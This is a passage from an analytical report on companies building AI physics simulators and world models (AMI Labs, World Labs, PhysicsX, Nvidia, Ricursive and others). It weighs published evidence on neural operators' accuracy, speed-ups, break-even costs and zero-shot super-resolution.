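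The Journal wrote that the fund would use AI to speed up the companies' automation. *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that the fund was connected to Prometheus, but that Prometheus itself was working on the stages before production, not on automating factories and laying off their workers. Both accounts could be right, since a factory's owner can automate it regardless of what Prometheus sells.

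Besides the data, owning a manufacturer may appeal to Prometheus because an owner keeps more of the savings than a software supplier would. Suppose a manufacturer sells $1 billion of goods a year at a cost of $900 million, and Prometheus's tools cut that cost by 5%. That would save $45 million a year and raise annual profit from $100 million to $145 million. A software supplier might charge a fifth of the saving, or $9 million. An owner would keep the full $45 million and could sell the company for perhaps 45% more.

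In June Bezos and Bajaj declined to discuss the $100 billion plan with Axios. On CNBC the same day, Bezos mentioned buying parts of companies. He said the plan was unfinished and didn't accept the interviewer's comparison with private equity. No report up to late November showed that the fund had raised its money or bought anything.

By then he was describing a more modest plan. According to 宇航猿, he said at the Semafor talk that physical manufacturing was too large for a "walled garden", that Prometheus would have to work with thousands of outside companies, and that it would invest in some of those that used its tools. An engine maker would hesitate to give its designs to a supplier that owned a rival engine maker. Small stakes in many companies would cause less alarm but would also give Prometheus less power to demand the data it needs.

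## Other ventures teaching AI about the physical world

Bezos has also invested in AMI Labs, which uses an approach that he says Prometheus doesn't. His investment office, Bezos Expeditions, joined the company's $1.03 billion funding round, announced in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started the Paris company to build world models from video and other sensor data. Other companies sell learned simulators for particular engineering jobs, or train AI to lay out chips. An ordinary language model can also do some of this work by running a solver. How much any of them competes with Accelerated Understanding depends mostly on what that company's model predicts.

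### World models from video and sensors

Companies use the term "world model" for very different products. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) sorts them by their output. A renderer produces images for people to look at. A simulator produces the state of the world, meaning the position, speed and other properties of everything in it. A planner produces actions for a robot or another agent. A chip designer needs a simulator, because the temperature inside a chip is part of the state. Tech.eu's *Zenithon raises $10M to build world models for extreme physics* (2026) applies the term to a start-up that simulates rockets and fusion reactors. Its product is a learned simulator.

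The best argument for learning from video is that a robot often has little other information. A solver needs the shape and material of every object before it can start, and nobody can supply those for a kitchen the robot has just entered. Nobody has an equation for what a child or a dog will do next, either. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, gives the example of a self-driving car that must predict what will happen if a child runs into the street.

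#### AMI Labs

AMI's models don't predict the video itself. AMI Labs argues on its website that much sensor data is unpredictable, so models that generate it work badly. Suppose a camera films a tree on a windy day, and one pixel in the next frame is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A model that minimises its squared error will predict 0.5, a grey that never occurs. Modern video models avoid this averaging by generating one possible future at random, but they still use a lot of computation on the movement of leaves, which doesn't matter to a passing driver.

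LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network, *E*, turns each frame *x* into a representation, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels. A predictor network, *P*, takes the current representation and an action *a*, such as turning the steering wheel, and predicts the next representation. Training reduces the error

$$L=\left\lVert P\big(E(x_t),a_t\big)-E(x_{t+1})\right\rVert^2$$

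The encoder can then discard the leaves and keep the position of the car ahead. An encoder that turned every frame into zeros would also bring the error to zero, so training needs an extra term that keeps the representations varied. To plan, a robot can run several actions through the predictor and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

An encoder that leaves out information is less useful to a chip designer, who wants to know the temperature in degrees at a particular place. Another network could convert the encoder's representation back into temperatures, but only if the encoder had kept the temperature information.

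LeCun wants industrial customers. *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* reports his suggestion that AMI could model an aircraft engine to help its manufacturer save fuel, cut emissions or make the engine more reliable. A model might learn which combinations of vibration and exhaust temperature come before a failure, even if nobody has a good equation for the wear that causes it. It would help less with an engine that hasn't been built, because it has produced no sensor data.

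AMI doesn't expect to sell a product for about five years, according to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*. But Nabla, a health-software company whose chief executive moved to the same job at AMI, will get first access to AMI's models, Fortune (2025) reported.

Research results so far are mixed. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October 2026, in which a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. But Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May showed that current models of the kind he favors are brittle. Goldman quotes LeCun as saying that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", which is too strong because a language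 model can run a solver.

#### World Labs

World Labs already sells its models. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who created the ImageNet picture database, co-founded the company in 2024. Its first product, Marble, generates 3D scenes, and SiliconANGLE (2025) listed plans from free to $95 a month. The company introduced a more capable model, Atlas, in September 2026 and released it with tools for developers on 12 November, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*.

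World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer trained on text, images, video and 3D data. Given a few photographs of a place, it can generate the view from any camera position, a video of up to a minute, or a 3D scene made of Gaussian splats (small, fuzzy blobs of colour). Customers can turn the splats into solid surfaces for a game. For robotics, the company filmed two large spaces with a phone and gave Atlas 24 frames of each. Atlas reconstructed the spaces and then generated what a robot's cameras would see as it moved around. This work usually starts with expensive scanning equipment.

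World Labs has published more numbers than most of its rivals. On seven sets of test scenes, Atlas placed 3D points with an average error of about 2.5%, against 2.9% for the best of five specialised models. An error of 2.5% is roughly ten centimetres for a wall four metres away. In another test, people judged which model better followed a camera path, and 75% to 94% of their votes favoured Atlas over various video models. This comparison was less fair, because World Labs gave Atlas the exact path but described it to the other models in words.

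Small errors of scale matter a lot in engineering, though an error of ten centimetres may be fine for steering a robot around a sofa. World Labs warns in its taxonomy that AI-generated objects can be the wrong size or have surfaces that pass through each other. A solid part that is 10% too large in every direction is a third heavier, and heat takes 21% longer to spread through it.

Cameras also miss most of what an engineer needs to know. A chip at 90°C looks the same as one at 40°C, and the pressure on a wing is invisible. So a model trained on ordinary video can produce a realistic-looking wing with no usable information about its lift. World Labs acknowledges that renderers can't be trusted to design a building. Marble partly addresses the problem by producing collision meshes, which mark where objects are solid so that a conventional physics engine can calculate their collisions.

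Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that the chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. World Labs had raised about $1 billion. The companies expect to complete the sale by the end of 2026 if regulators approve it. AMD wants to design its chips for new uses of AI, and world models need a lot of chips. Goldman reports that the start-up Odyssey uses a whole Nvidia chip, costing up to $40,000, for each person who runs its Odyssey 2 model through its developer interface.

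### Simulators for particular engineering jobs

PhysicsX, a London company, has a business much closer to Accelerated Understanding's. It trains AI simulators for manufacturers, whose engineers can change the shape of a part and within seconds see its predicted behavior. Its chief executive, Jacomo Corbo, who used to plan race strategy for the Renault Formula 1 team, founded the company with a former colleague, the physicist Robin Tuluie.

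The argument for this approach is that a manufacturer has a specific problem and already has the tools and data to work on it. A simulator for one family of turbine blades only has to be accurate for those blades, and the manufacturer can check it against its own solver. Subhani (2026) reports in *AI scale-up PhysicsX comes to Singapore with ambition to accelerate industrial innovation* that Corbo tells customers they can keep their existing software. The PhysicsX platform connects to customers' design programs, solvers and archives of past designs.

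The weakness is that the simulator has to be trained from scratch for each new kind of part. Suppose a solver takes ten hours per design and the simulator needs 500 solved designs for training. The solver must run for 5,000 hours before the simulator can give its first quick answer, so the manufacturer saves computing time only if it would otherwise have run the solver on more than 500 designs. If a model already trained on other parts needed just 50 examples, that threshold would fall to about 50 designs, not counting the computing time for the earlier training.

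PhysicsX is developing such models, which it calls Large Physics Models, with part of the $300 million it announced in June at a valuation of about $2.4 billion (PhysicsX, 2026). This moves it towards the general model that Accelerated Understanding started with. It also has a head start in sales. The company has more than 300 employees and says it more than doubled its number of customers in a year. Subhani names the aerospace company Leonardo, the carmaker Audi and the mining company Rio Tinto among its partners. Its largest markets are aerospace and defence, followed by semiconductors, where it works mostly with makers of manufacturing equipment.

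This growth is good evidence that manufacturers will pay for learned simulators, but not that the simulators are accurate. Subhani writes that training on operational data makes the results more accurate as well as faster, which is plausible mainly for conditions similar to those in the data.

BeyondMath, another British company, takes a technical approach closer to Anandkumar and Jenik's. In the press release *BeyondMath raises US$18.5m to scale foundational physics AI model*, published by the engineering association NAFEMS, the company says it trains one foundation model directly on the basic laws of physics. It calls this the world's largest foundational physics model but doesn't give its size, so outsiders can't compare it in size with Accelerated Understanding's model.

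BeyondMath claims speeds up to 1,000 times those of traditional supercomputing, which would cut a day-long simulation to 86 seconds. The release omits the size of the errors and the hardware used for the comparison. A three-year, $19 million project with the aerospace supplier Honeywell is a better sign of demand, and its budget exceeds BeyondMath's entire seed round. The project is meant to simulate hundreds of versions of aircraft components and improve the channels that carry fluid and heat through them.

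Some companies also specialize in chip cooling. On the day Accelerated Understanding launched, Electronic Design's *AI Accelerates Physics Simulations* (2026) featured Vinci, which also claims to make physical simulations of electronics up to 1,000 times faster. A chip maker that only needs heat simulations may see no reason to pay for a model that also covers geothermal wells.

None of these simulators could control a robot. A fluid simulator can predict the airflow around a robot's arm once someone has supplied the arm's shape and movement, but it can't find a cup in a camera image or decide that the arm should reach for it.

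#### Nvidia's tools

Nvidia sells chips to many of these companies and gives away much of the software they need. According to Nvidia, its PhysicsNeMo framework helps developers train and test physics models, its Apollo family provides ready-made models, and its Omniverse platform lets engineers view the results as they change a design. The company also publishes data sets for training and comparing models.

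Nvidia's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics* describes how Northrop Grumman combined these tools in its work on spacecraft thrusters. The company used Nvidia software to speed up its solver and produced a large set of nozzle simulations. It used them to build a learned simulator on Luminary Cloud's platform, which runs on Nvidia's physics models. Its engineers could then explore thousands of nozzle designs without running the solver for each one.

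NVIDIA Research lists Jean Kossaifi as the leader of its group for this work and Nikola Kovachki as a member, and both have written papers on neural operators with Anandkumar. The group maintains NeuralOperator, a free software library for building and testing these networks. A large manufacturer with enough data and a few specialists could use it to train its own neural operator. To win that customer, Accelerated Understanding would have to offer something the free tools don't, such as a model that is already trained on several kinds of physics or can handle much larger grids.

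Nvidia can make money whichever approach succeeds. It has invested in both AMI and PhysicsX, and it builds world models of its own.

### Chip layouts and code

Ricursive Intelligence trains AI to decide where the parts of a chip should go. At Google, its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, created AlphaChip, which helped lay out four generations of Google's AI chips. They explained their methods in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, a Ricursive investor.

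One block of a chip can have millions of components to place. AlphaChip used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries many layouts, receives a score for each and gradually becomes more likely to produce good ones. The score has roughly the form

$$\text{score}=-(W+\lambda C+\gamma D)$$

where *W* is the estimated length of the wires, *C* measures congestion (too many wires passing through the same area) and *D* measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights *λ* and *γ* set how much congestion and density count.

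At first the researchers scored layouts by half-perimeter wire length, a standard measure in academic papers. For each wire, this is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around the points the wire connects, so a wire joining points at (0, 0), (5, 1) and (3, 4) scores 5 + 4 = 9. Goldie recalled that Google's chip designers were "kind of angry" when they saw the results, because they cared about the real length of the wires, congestion, power and timing. The researchers then worked with them on fast ways to estimate these, and used commercial design software to check that a better score meant a better chip.

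A big advantage of this approach is that the customer gets a design instead of a prediction. The AI can also practise on artificial chips, and Goldie expects these to provide far more training data than customers could. AlphaChip sometimes arranged components in curves or rings, which shortened the wires. Human designers would have found these layouts too complicated or risky to try.

Researchers have argued for years about how good AlphaChip was. A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California San Diego reported in 2023 that its reconstruction of the method often did worse than older techniques. Google's team replied that the group hadn't first trained the system on other chips and had used too little computing power. Google has repeatedly used the layouts in real chips, which is strong evidence that they worked but doesn't show how much better they were than the best alternative.

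The score above doesn't include temperature. If two busy parts of a chip exchange a lot of data, putting them side by side shortens the wires but also puts two hot spots together. A fast thermal simulator could add a penalty for the highest temperature to the score, so Accelerated Understanding might supply companies like Ricursive rather than compete with them. Ricursive's AI would not be directly useful for designing a valve or predicting the weather.

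Ricursive wants to cover the whole chip design process. Engineers write a digital chip's logic as code before anyone lays out the chip, and a language model can also write and test that code. The company intends to sell first to chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek, and later hopes to sell custom chip designs to companies that employ no chip designers. Investors put in $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026.

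### Language models that run solvers

An engineer can also give the job to an agent, a language model that can operate other software, including a conventional solver. If the solver reports an error, the agent corrects the input files and tries again. The language model predicts only text, so the temperature predictions come from the solver.

This may be the most serious competition for all companies that train specialized physics models. An agent needs no new physical training data, it can work on anything the solver can handle, and an engineer can check its answer by refining the grid. It improves whenever an AI laboratory releases a better language model. Bajaj described the delay in setting up simulations at the Semafor talk, and an agent could also remove much of that delay.

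It can't remove the time the solver takes. If each run lasts an hour, comparing a thousand chip layouts one after another takes six weeks. A learned simulator that needs five seconds per layout would finish in 83 minutes.

An agent can also set up the wrong problem without getting an error message. For example, if a chip produces 100 watts and the thin layer between it and its cooler adds 0.1°C per watt, an agent that leaves out the layer will predict a chip temperature 10°C too low.

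Mudur and colleagues tested language models on such work in FEABench, a 2025 set of engineering problems for the commercial solver COMSOL. With their best method, 88% of the commands were executable. This is evidence that agents can operate a solver, but weaker evidence that engineers can trust their answers, because commands that run can still describe the wrong chip. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and current ones would probably do much better.

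Engineers can use agents and learned simulators together. An agent could use a learned simulator to pick the most promising layouts, then run the solver only on those. Prometheus is building a similar combination.

The table compares the approaches as of early December 2026:

| Approach | Company | Training data | Output | Disclosed funding | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General physics model | Accelerated Understanding | Solver results and physical equations | Physical quantities across space and time | None | A query with 5 trillion data points, but no error figures |
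| AI for the whole engineering process | Prometheus | Its own simulations and some manufacturers' test results | Designs and simulations | $12 billion at $41 billion (June 2026) | Bezos's account of designs finished in 12 hours |
| World model that predicts representations | AMI Labs | Video and other sensor data | Predicted representations, for use in planning | $1.03 billion at $3.5 billion before the new money (March 2026) | Research papers, but no product |
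| World model that generates scenes | World Labs | Text, images, video and 3D data | Images, video and 3D scenes | About $1 billion, before AMD's $8.2 billion offer (September 2026) | A public product and its own benchmark results |
| Simulators for particular jobs | PhysicsX | Solver results and operational data | Behaviour of a part or machine | $300 million at about $2.4 billion (June 2026) | Named partners and reported sales growth |
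| General model for engineering simulation | BeyondMath | Basic laws of physics | Airflow, heat and other physical behaviour | $18.5 million seed round | Honeywell project and a claimed 1,000-fold speed-up |
| Tools and ready-made physics models | Nvidia | Simulations and observations | Software, models and data sets | Listed company | Free software and published research |
| AI for chip design | Ricursive Intelligence | Mostly artificial chip designs | Chip layouts, and later whole designs | $300 million at $4 billion (January 2026) | The founders' earlier work on Google's chips |
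| Agents that run solvers | Various AI laboratories | Mostly text and code | Solver input files and reports | Not applicable | FEABench results from 2025 |

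## What the evidence says about accuracy, speed and generality

Accelerated Understanding has published no error figures for its model. The best evidence on its approach therefore comes from neural operators for weather, medical catheters and fusion reactors that Anandkumar built with other researchers before the launch, and from tests of similar networks by people outside her group.

### Can learned simulators replace solvers and experiments?

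#### Weather forecasts

Learned simulators have their strongest record in weather. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which solves the equations of the atmosphere. In 2022 Anandkumar was on the team that introduced FourCastNet, a network that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then repeats the process from that prediction. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues reported in *FourCastNet* (2022) that the network's forecasts were about as good as those of the IFS for three days and slightly worse for the rest of the week.

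FourCastNet was also about 45,000 times faster than the IFS for the same number of computers. Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in a second *FourCastNet* paper, put the figure at 80,000. But the IFS did much more work, handling more than 150 quantities on a finer grid, while FourCastNet predicted 20.

Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, set a harder test. Weather is chaotic, so forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with small differences built in, and see how far they spread apart. The team trained a new network on the weather of 1980 to 2016 and compared its ensembles with those of the IFS for the whole of 2020. The network did better. One of the scores was the continuous ranked probability score:

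$$\text{CRPS}=\operatorname{mean}|X-y|-\tfrac12\operatorname{mean}|X-X'|$$

Here *y* is what happened, and *X* and *X′* are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. Lower scores are better. If the temperature is 30°C, a single forecast of 31°C scores 1. An ensemble with one forecast of 29°C and one of 31°C scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because its spread gave a fair idea of the uncertainty.

FourCastNet 3 made a 15-day forecast in 60 seconds on one Nvidia chip, about 60 times faster than the IFS, which takes about an hour on 96 conventional processors. Bonev and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware and the grids were different. The IFS has points 9 kilometres apart, against about 28 for the network, so it calculates roughly ten times as many in each layer of the atmosphere. This makes the network's advantage look larger, while the IFS's use of more processors makes it look smaller. Training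 the network took about 90,000 chip-hours, which would cost $450,000 at $5 an hour, a small sum for a forecasting centre that would use it every day.

The team scored forecasts against ERA5, the historical reconstruction that also supplied the training data. This is a weakness of the test, because ERA5 combines measurements with a numerical model, and a network could score slightly better by learning ERA5's quirks. Researchers have also worried that networks would miss record-breaking weather, since the training data contain nothing so extreme.

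*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) addressed both concerns for heat. It found that AI ensembles predicted record heat better than the IFS ensemble in every region and at every forecast length tested, and the result held when checked against weather station measurements. Earlier studies had favoured conventional models on such records, but they compared single forecasts. If there is a one-in-five chance of 45°C and the temperature will otherwise be 38°C, a network that minimises its squared error will forecast the average, 39.4°C, and miss the record, while a good ensemble will have a fifth of its forecasts at 45°C.

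The weather results are about as good as evidence for learned simulators gets, but weather suits them unusually well. Measurements correct the training data, so a network can learn to be more accurate than the solver. Forecasters also find out within days whether a prediction was right, and they always model the same planet, whereas a chip designer wants a prediction for an object that nobody has built.

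The results also give little evidence on whether the network has to be a neural operator. Bonev and colleagues write that most leading AI weather models use transformers or other standard designs, and one of these, Google DeepMind's GenCast, was very slightly more accurate than FourCastNet 3. The first FourCastNet was a hybrid that grouped the map into patches, as a transformer does, and mixed them with Fourier layers.

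#### The catheter

*AI-aided Geometric Design of Anti-infection Catheters* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes the work behind Anandkumar's main example of simulation replacing experiments. The team described the shape of the obstacles inside the tube with four numbers: the length of the base, the height, the position of the tip and the gap to the next obstacle. A solver produced training examples in 10 minutes, the network trained for 20 minutes, and a search with the trained network found the best shape in 15 seconds. The team estimated that the same search with a conventional solver would take three days. Even counting the time to produce data and train, which most speed claims leave out, the network was about 140 times faster.

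The hundredfold fall in contamination that Anandkumar described to Business Standard comes from laboratory tests on 3D-printed tubes. The team connected one end of each tube to a reservoir of *E. coli* for an hour, then cut the tube into pieces and counted the colonies that grew from the liquid in each piece. With no flow, the new design had about ten times fewer bacteria than a smooth tube, and at 8.9 millilitres an hour it had more than a hundred times fewer. Adults typically produce 25 to 60 millilitres of urine an hour, but the researchers chose slower flows because bacteria travel further upstream in them. The tests involved no patients, and patients may need a catheter for much longer than an hour.

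Only part of this result is due to the neural operator. The hundredfold figure is for a tube with obstacles compared with one without, and the researchers already knew from ordinary simulations that obstacles hold bacteria back. In simulation, the network's best shape performed about 20% better than the shapes in its training data. The shape had only four adjustable numbers, so a much simpler statistical model might have found a similar one.

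In the first small test channels, the researchers saw bacteria gathering near a sharp corner, so they rounded the corners before printing the tubes. Simulation saved them from making many prototypes, but they still needed some.

#### Fusion and the million-fold claim

The most dramatic speed claim concerns fusion reactors, which use magnets to hold a very hot gas called a plasma in place. Caltech and Latent Space both repeat the claim that neural operators can predict plasma disruptions a million times faster than standard simulations. *Plasma Surrogate Modelling using Fourier Neural Operators* (Gopakumar, Pamela and colleagues, 2023), which Anandkumar co-wrote, reports a speed-up of this size, but for a simpler problem. Its simulations show blobs of plasma drifting across a two-dimensional square, with all magnetic fields and currents set to zero.

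Each solver run took about 350 core-hours, or 7.3 hours on the 48 cores that the team used for its largest data set. The network took 0.03 seconds, but it predicted only the first quarter of the simulation because its errors grew as it went on. It was nearly 900,000 times faster than a full solver run, or about 220,000 times faster when both are compared over that first quarter.

That is still very fast, but training the network for this case took 1,500 solver runs, or 525,000 core-hours. An engineer who wanted to study a hundred blobs would have used less computing time by running the solver a hundred times.

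The same study includes a more convincing use of the network. The team trained it on camera images from MAST, a British fusion experiment, and it learned to predict the next frames. An earlier paper from the project, *Fourier Neural Operator for Plasma Modelling* (2023), reports that the network could forecast a whole experiment in half the time the experiment lasted. Operators need forecasts early enough to react to the plasma, so a network can be valuable to them regardless of how it compares with a solver.

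#### The weak-baselines review

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how often such speed claims are fair. Their review, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers 82 articles that used machine learning on equations for fluids and related problems. Of these, 76 claimed to beat conventional methods. McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules to each comparison:

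1. The network and the solver must be equally accurate, or take equally long.
2. The solver must be an efficient one for the problem.

Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. The first rule is easy to break by accident. Researchers produce training data with a very accurate solver, train a less accurate network on it, and then compare the speeds of the two. But the solver would also be much faster if it were run at lower accuracy. The same solver could be a thousand times faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one.

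McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In seven cases the solver beat the network. These are some of the results:

| Network and problem | Original claim for the network | Against a stronger solver |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet (another neural operator), one-dimensional transport | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
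| Physics-informed DeepONet, a steepening wave | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Neural Green's function, Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the first row, the original solver used a grid with 64 points on each side. McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy with only seven cells on each side, using a method that stores several numbers in each cell. The network still had some advantage, but it ran on a graphics chip, while the solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

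They judged the comparison in the earlier plasma paper unfair because nobody had made the solver less accurate to match the network. They also thought 160 processor-hours was unusually long for a two-dimensional problem of this kind, and suspected an inefficient method.

Unfavourable results are rarely published. In a sample of 232 abstracts that reported results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. This imbalance suggests that researchers hid some failures, but doesn't prove it.

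McGreivy and Hakim wrote to the researchers behind each article they reviewed and got 15 replies, covering 23 articles. Seven replies agreed with them, six disagreed and two supplied more information. After these replies, they changed seven entries in their tables. The review stops at April 2023 and leaves out weather, flow through porous rock and ordinary heat conduction, so its 79% doesn't apply to FourCastNet or to the temperature of a chip. It still shows that a large speed-up needs checking before anyone relies on it.

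#### How many runs a network needs to pay for itself

A fair comparison also has to include the work done before the first prediction. McGreivy and Hakim suggest reporting the number of predictions, *N*, at which a network and a solver have cost the same. It is

$$N=\frac{C_{\text{data}}+C_{\text{train}}}{t_B\,(1-1/s)}$$

where *C*<sub>data</sub> and *C*<sub>train</sub> are the times needed to produce the data and train the network, *t*<sub>B</sub> is the solver's time for one run at the network's accuracy, and *s* is the network's speed-up over that solver.

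Suppose a chip maker's solver takes an hour per layout. The company runs it on 1,000 layouts and spends another 200 hours training a network on the results, for a total of 1,200 hours. The network answers in 3.6 seconds, a thousand times faster than the solver, and recovers that time after about 1,201 new layouts. A network a hundred times slower would need about 1,333, so most of the thousandfold speed-up has little effect on how many layouts are needed. But if a coarser solver could match the network's accuracy in 36 seconds, the number would rise to more than 133,000.

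*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026), a review from October, applies this accounting to the original Fourier neural operator paper. That paper's showcase application was to work out a fluid's initial state from its final state, which required about 30,000 runs of a flow simulation. The network took 0.005 seconds per run instead of 2.2, making it 440 times faster, but the whole job was only about 1.5 times faster once data and training were included.

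Other recent work is more favourable to the networks. *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and Roberts, 2026) measured how many times several networks had to be run before they saved as much computation as it took to build them, compared with solvers of equal accuracy. It found that networks compare better as problems become harder, for instance with more dimensions or longer predictions. That favours Accelerated Understanding, which wants customers with large, slow simulations. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Stuart, 2026) found that neural operators compete best when the user needs only low or moderate accuracy, and that solvers do better when the user needs high accuracy.

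#### Copying the solver's mistakes

In *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, Patel (2026) measured how closely networks copy the errors of the solvers that produced their training data. He trained networks on data from different solvers for the same simple equation, which describes a pattern moving without changing shape. He then sent single waves through each network and measured how much they shrank and how far they moved. Each network reproduced its own solver's errors, and the difference between two networks trained on different solvers' data was more than 99.8% of what perfect imitation would produce.

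The errors can be large. One of the simplest solvers for this equation, the upwind scheme, flattens waves that should keep their height. With 16 grid points per wave and a time step in which the wave moves half a grid point, the wave shrinks by 1.9% per step and is at 14% of its correct height after 100 steps. A network that copied this solver exactly would have zero error against the solver's data, but its wave would be 86% too low after those 100 steps.

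This weakness affects most published accuracy figures, because researchers usually test a network on data from the same solver that produced its training data. Training on the equations as well, as Anandkumar and Jenik do, should reduce such errors. Only a comparison with measurements or a much better solver would show by how much.

A blind test could settle whether a network can do a solver's job for chips. A manufacturer would choose some new layouts, and Accelerated Understanding and a team of solver specialists would each predict the temperatures before anyone built the chips. The specialists could use any grid that matched the network's accuracy. After measuring the real chips, the manufacturer would publish both sets of errors and the number of layouts at which the network becomes cheaper than the solver, including the cost of data and training. To show that simulation can replace experiments,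 the manufacturer would also need to report how many designs failed after the network approved them.

### Does a neural operator stay accurate on finer grids?

Accelerated Understanding's largest query was five times the size of its largest reported training input, so it probably depended on the network working beyond the grids it had trained on. A neural operator can run on a finer grid than its training data used, but its results there may be wrong. For example, if the training data give the temperature every tenth of a millimetre, they don't directly show whether the network is right halfway between two of those points.

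Zero-shot super-resolution is the ability to train on a coarse grid and predict accurately on a finer one without further training. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, point out that people confuse it with discretization invariance, which means that the output converges as the input grid gets finer. A discretization-invariant network can still be wrong at new output points.

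They proved that the problem is sometimes impossible. They constructed a set of simple operators that agree at every point of the coarse grid and differ in between. A single example is enough to learn the right answer on the coarse grid. On a grid *m* times finer, however, there is a case in which the mean squared error of any method is at least

$$\frac{a^2}{4}\left(1-\frac1m\right)$$

where *a* is the smallest size the input can have. If *a* is 1, the error is at least 0.125 on a grid twice as fine and approaches 0.25 on very fine ones, however many examples the network has trained on. The examples contain no information about the missing points, so a better network design can't help.

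Real physics is usually less awkward. Subedi and Tewari also proved that super-resolution can work if the true answer and the network's output are both smooth enough, in the sense that

$$|w(y_1)-w(y_2)|\le c\,|y_1-y_2|^{\alpha}$$

for any two points *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, with fixed *c* and an *α* between 0 and 1. Suppose the temperature in a chip never changes by more than 20°C per millimetre, which is the case *α* = 1. If the grid points are a tenth of a millimetre apart, the temperature halfway between two of them is within 1°C of both. Heat therefore suits a neural operator well, as do many problems in which differences spread out and fade. A shock wave in front of a fast aircraft is much harder, because the pressure jumps almost at once.

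#### Tests on three standard problems

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, tested the Fourier neural operator on data sets that researchers in this field commonly use. They trained networks at one resolution and tried them at others:

| Problem | Range of grid points along each side | Variation in error between grids |
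|---|---:|---:|
| Darcy flow (water pressure in porous rock) | 16 to 128 | 1× |
| Burgers' equation (a steepening wave) | 128 to 1,024 | 2× |
| Navier–Stokes equations (fluid flow) | 64 to 510 | 10× |

A finer grid has more points and can also show finer detail. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested these two effects separately. First they removed all the fine detail from the data, so that the coarse and fine grids held exactly the same pattern and the network only had to reproduce it at more points. The network still added false ripples, at frequencies that appeared in neither the training data nor the test data. Then they kept the grid the same and added detail that the network hadn't trained on, and the network got that wrong too. For flows that change over time, the errors built up from step to step.

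These results seem to contradict Caltech's report that neural operators trained on 128 × 128 grids stayed accurate on 256 × 256 grids, but both could be right. The Caltech team only doubled the resolution, while Sakarvadia and colleagues tested resolutions up to eight times finer. The Caltech team also used its own method for building neural operators, which may avoid some of the errors.

A network can also have a low average error while missing fine detail, because broad patterns account for nearly all the variation in most physical data. If they make up 99.9% of the variation, measured by squares, a network could leave out every fine detail and still have an average error of only about 3%. This may be why the error for Darcy flow hardly varied, even though a network trained on a 16-point grid produced visible stripes on a 128-point one. A designer looking for the hottest spot in a chip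 could need the missing detail.

#### Possible remedies

Sakarvadia and colleagues tested two remedies that other researchers had proposed. One was to penalise the network for violating the equation, as Anandkumar and Jenik do. They gave the penalty between 10% and 50% of the weight in training. The networks did worse than with no penalty, and got worse as the penalty's weight increased. This is some evidence against the founders' claim that equations provide especially useful feedback. But the researchers seem to have trained each network at a single resolution, so they didn't test the most promising version of the idea, which combines coarse solver data with a penalty on a much finer grid.

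The other remedy was to limit the network to the frequencies in its training data. This mostly prevented false ripples, but such a network can't predict detail finer than it was trained on, and people usually want a finer grid to get that detail.

Training on several resolutions together did work. The networks were most accurate at resolutions they had trained on, and a small share of fine examples was enough. If 70% of the examples have 16 points on each side and 10% each have 32, 64 and 128, the data set contains only a seventh as many numbers as one made entirely of the finest grids. Anandkumar recommends a very similar approach, training on plentiful coarse data and then on a few fine simulations. But this requires running some fine simulations, so the ability to predict at finer resolutions no longer comes without extra computation.

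The fivefold increase in points in the company's largest query may have made the grid only modestly finer. If the increase was spread evenly over three dimensions of space and one of time, the grid was about 1.5 times finer in each, less than the doubling in the Caltech test. If all the extra points were in one dimension, the grid was five times finer there. The query may instead have covered a larger region or a longer period at the same resolution, which would test a different ability.

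A solver may become more accurate than a network as the grid gets finer, even if the network stays equally accurate on every grid. Halving the grid spacing cuts the error of a common type of solver to a quarter, so an error of 4% falls to 1% and then to 0.25%. A network with an error of 2% is more accurate than the solver on the first grid but less accurate on the two finer ones, unless more training improves it. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* also concludes that finer resolution puts networks at a disadvantage when they are compared with solvers at equal accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that networks do better on harder problems, which is compatible with this because a problem can be hard for a solver even when the user doesn't need a very precise answer.

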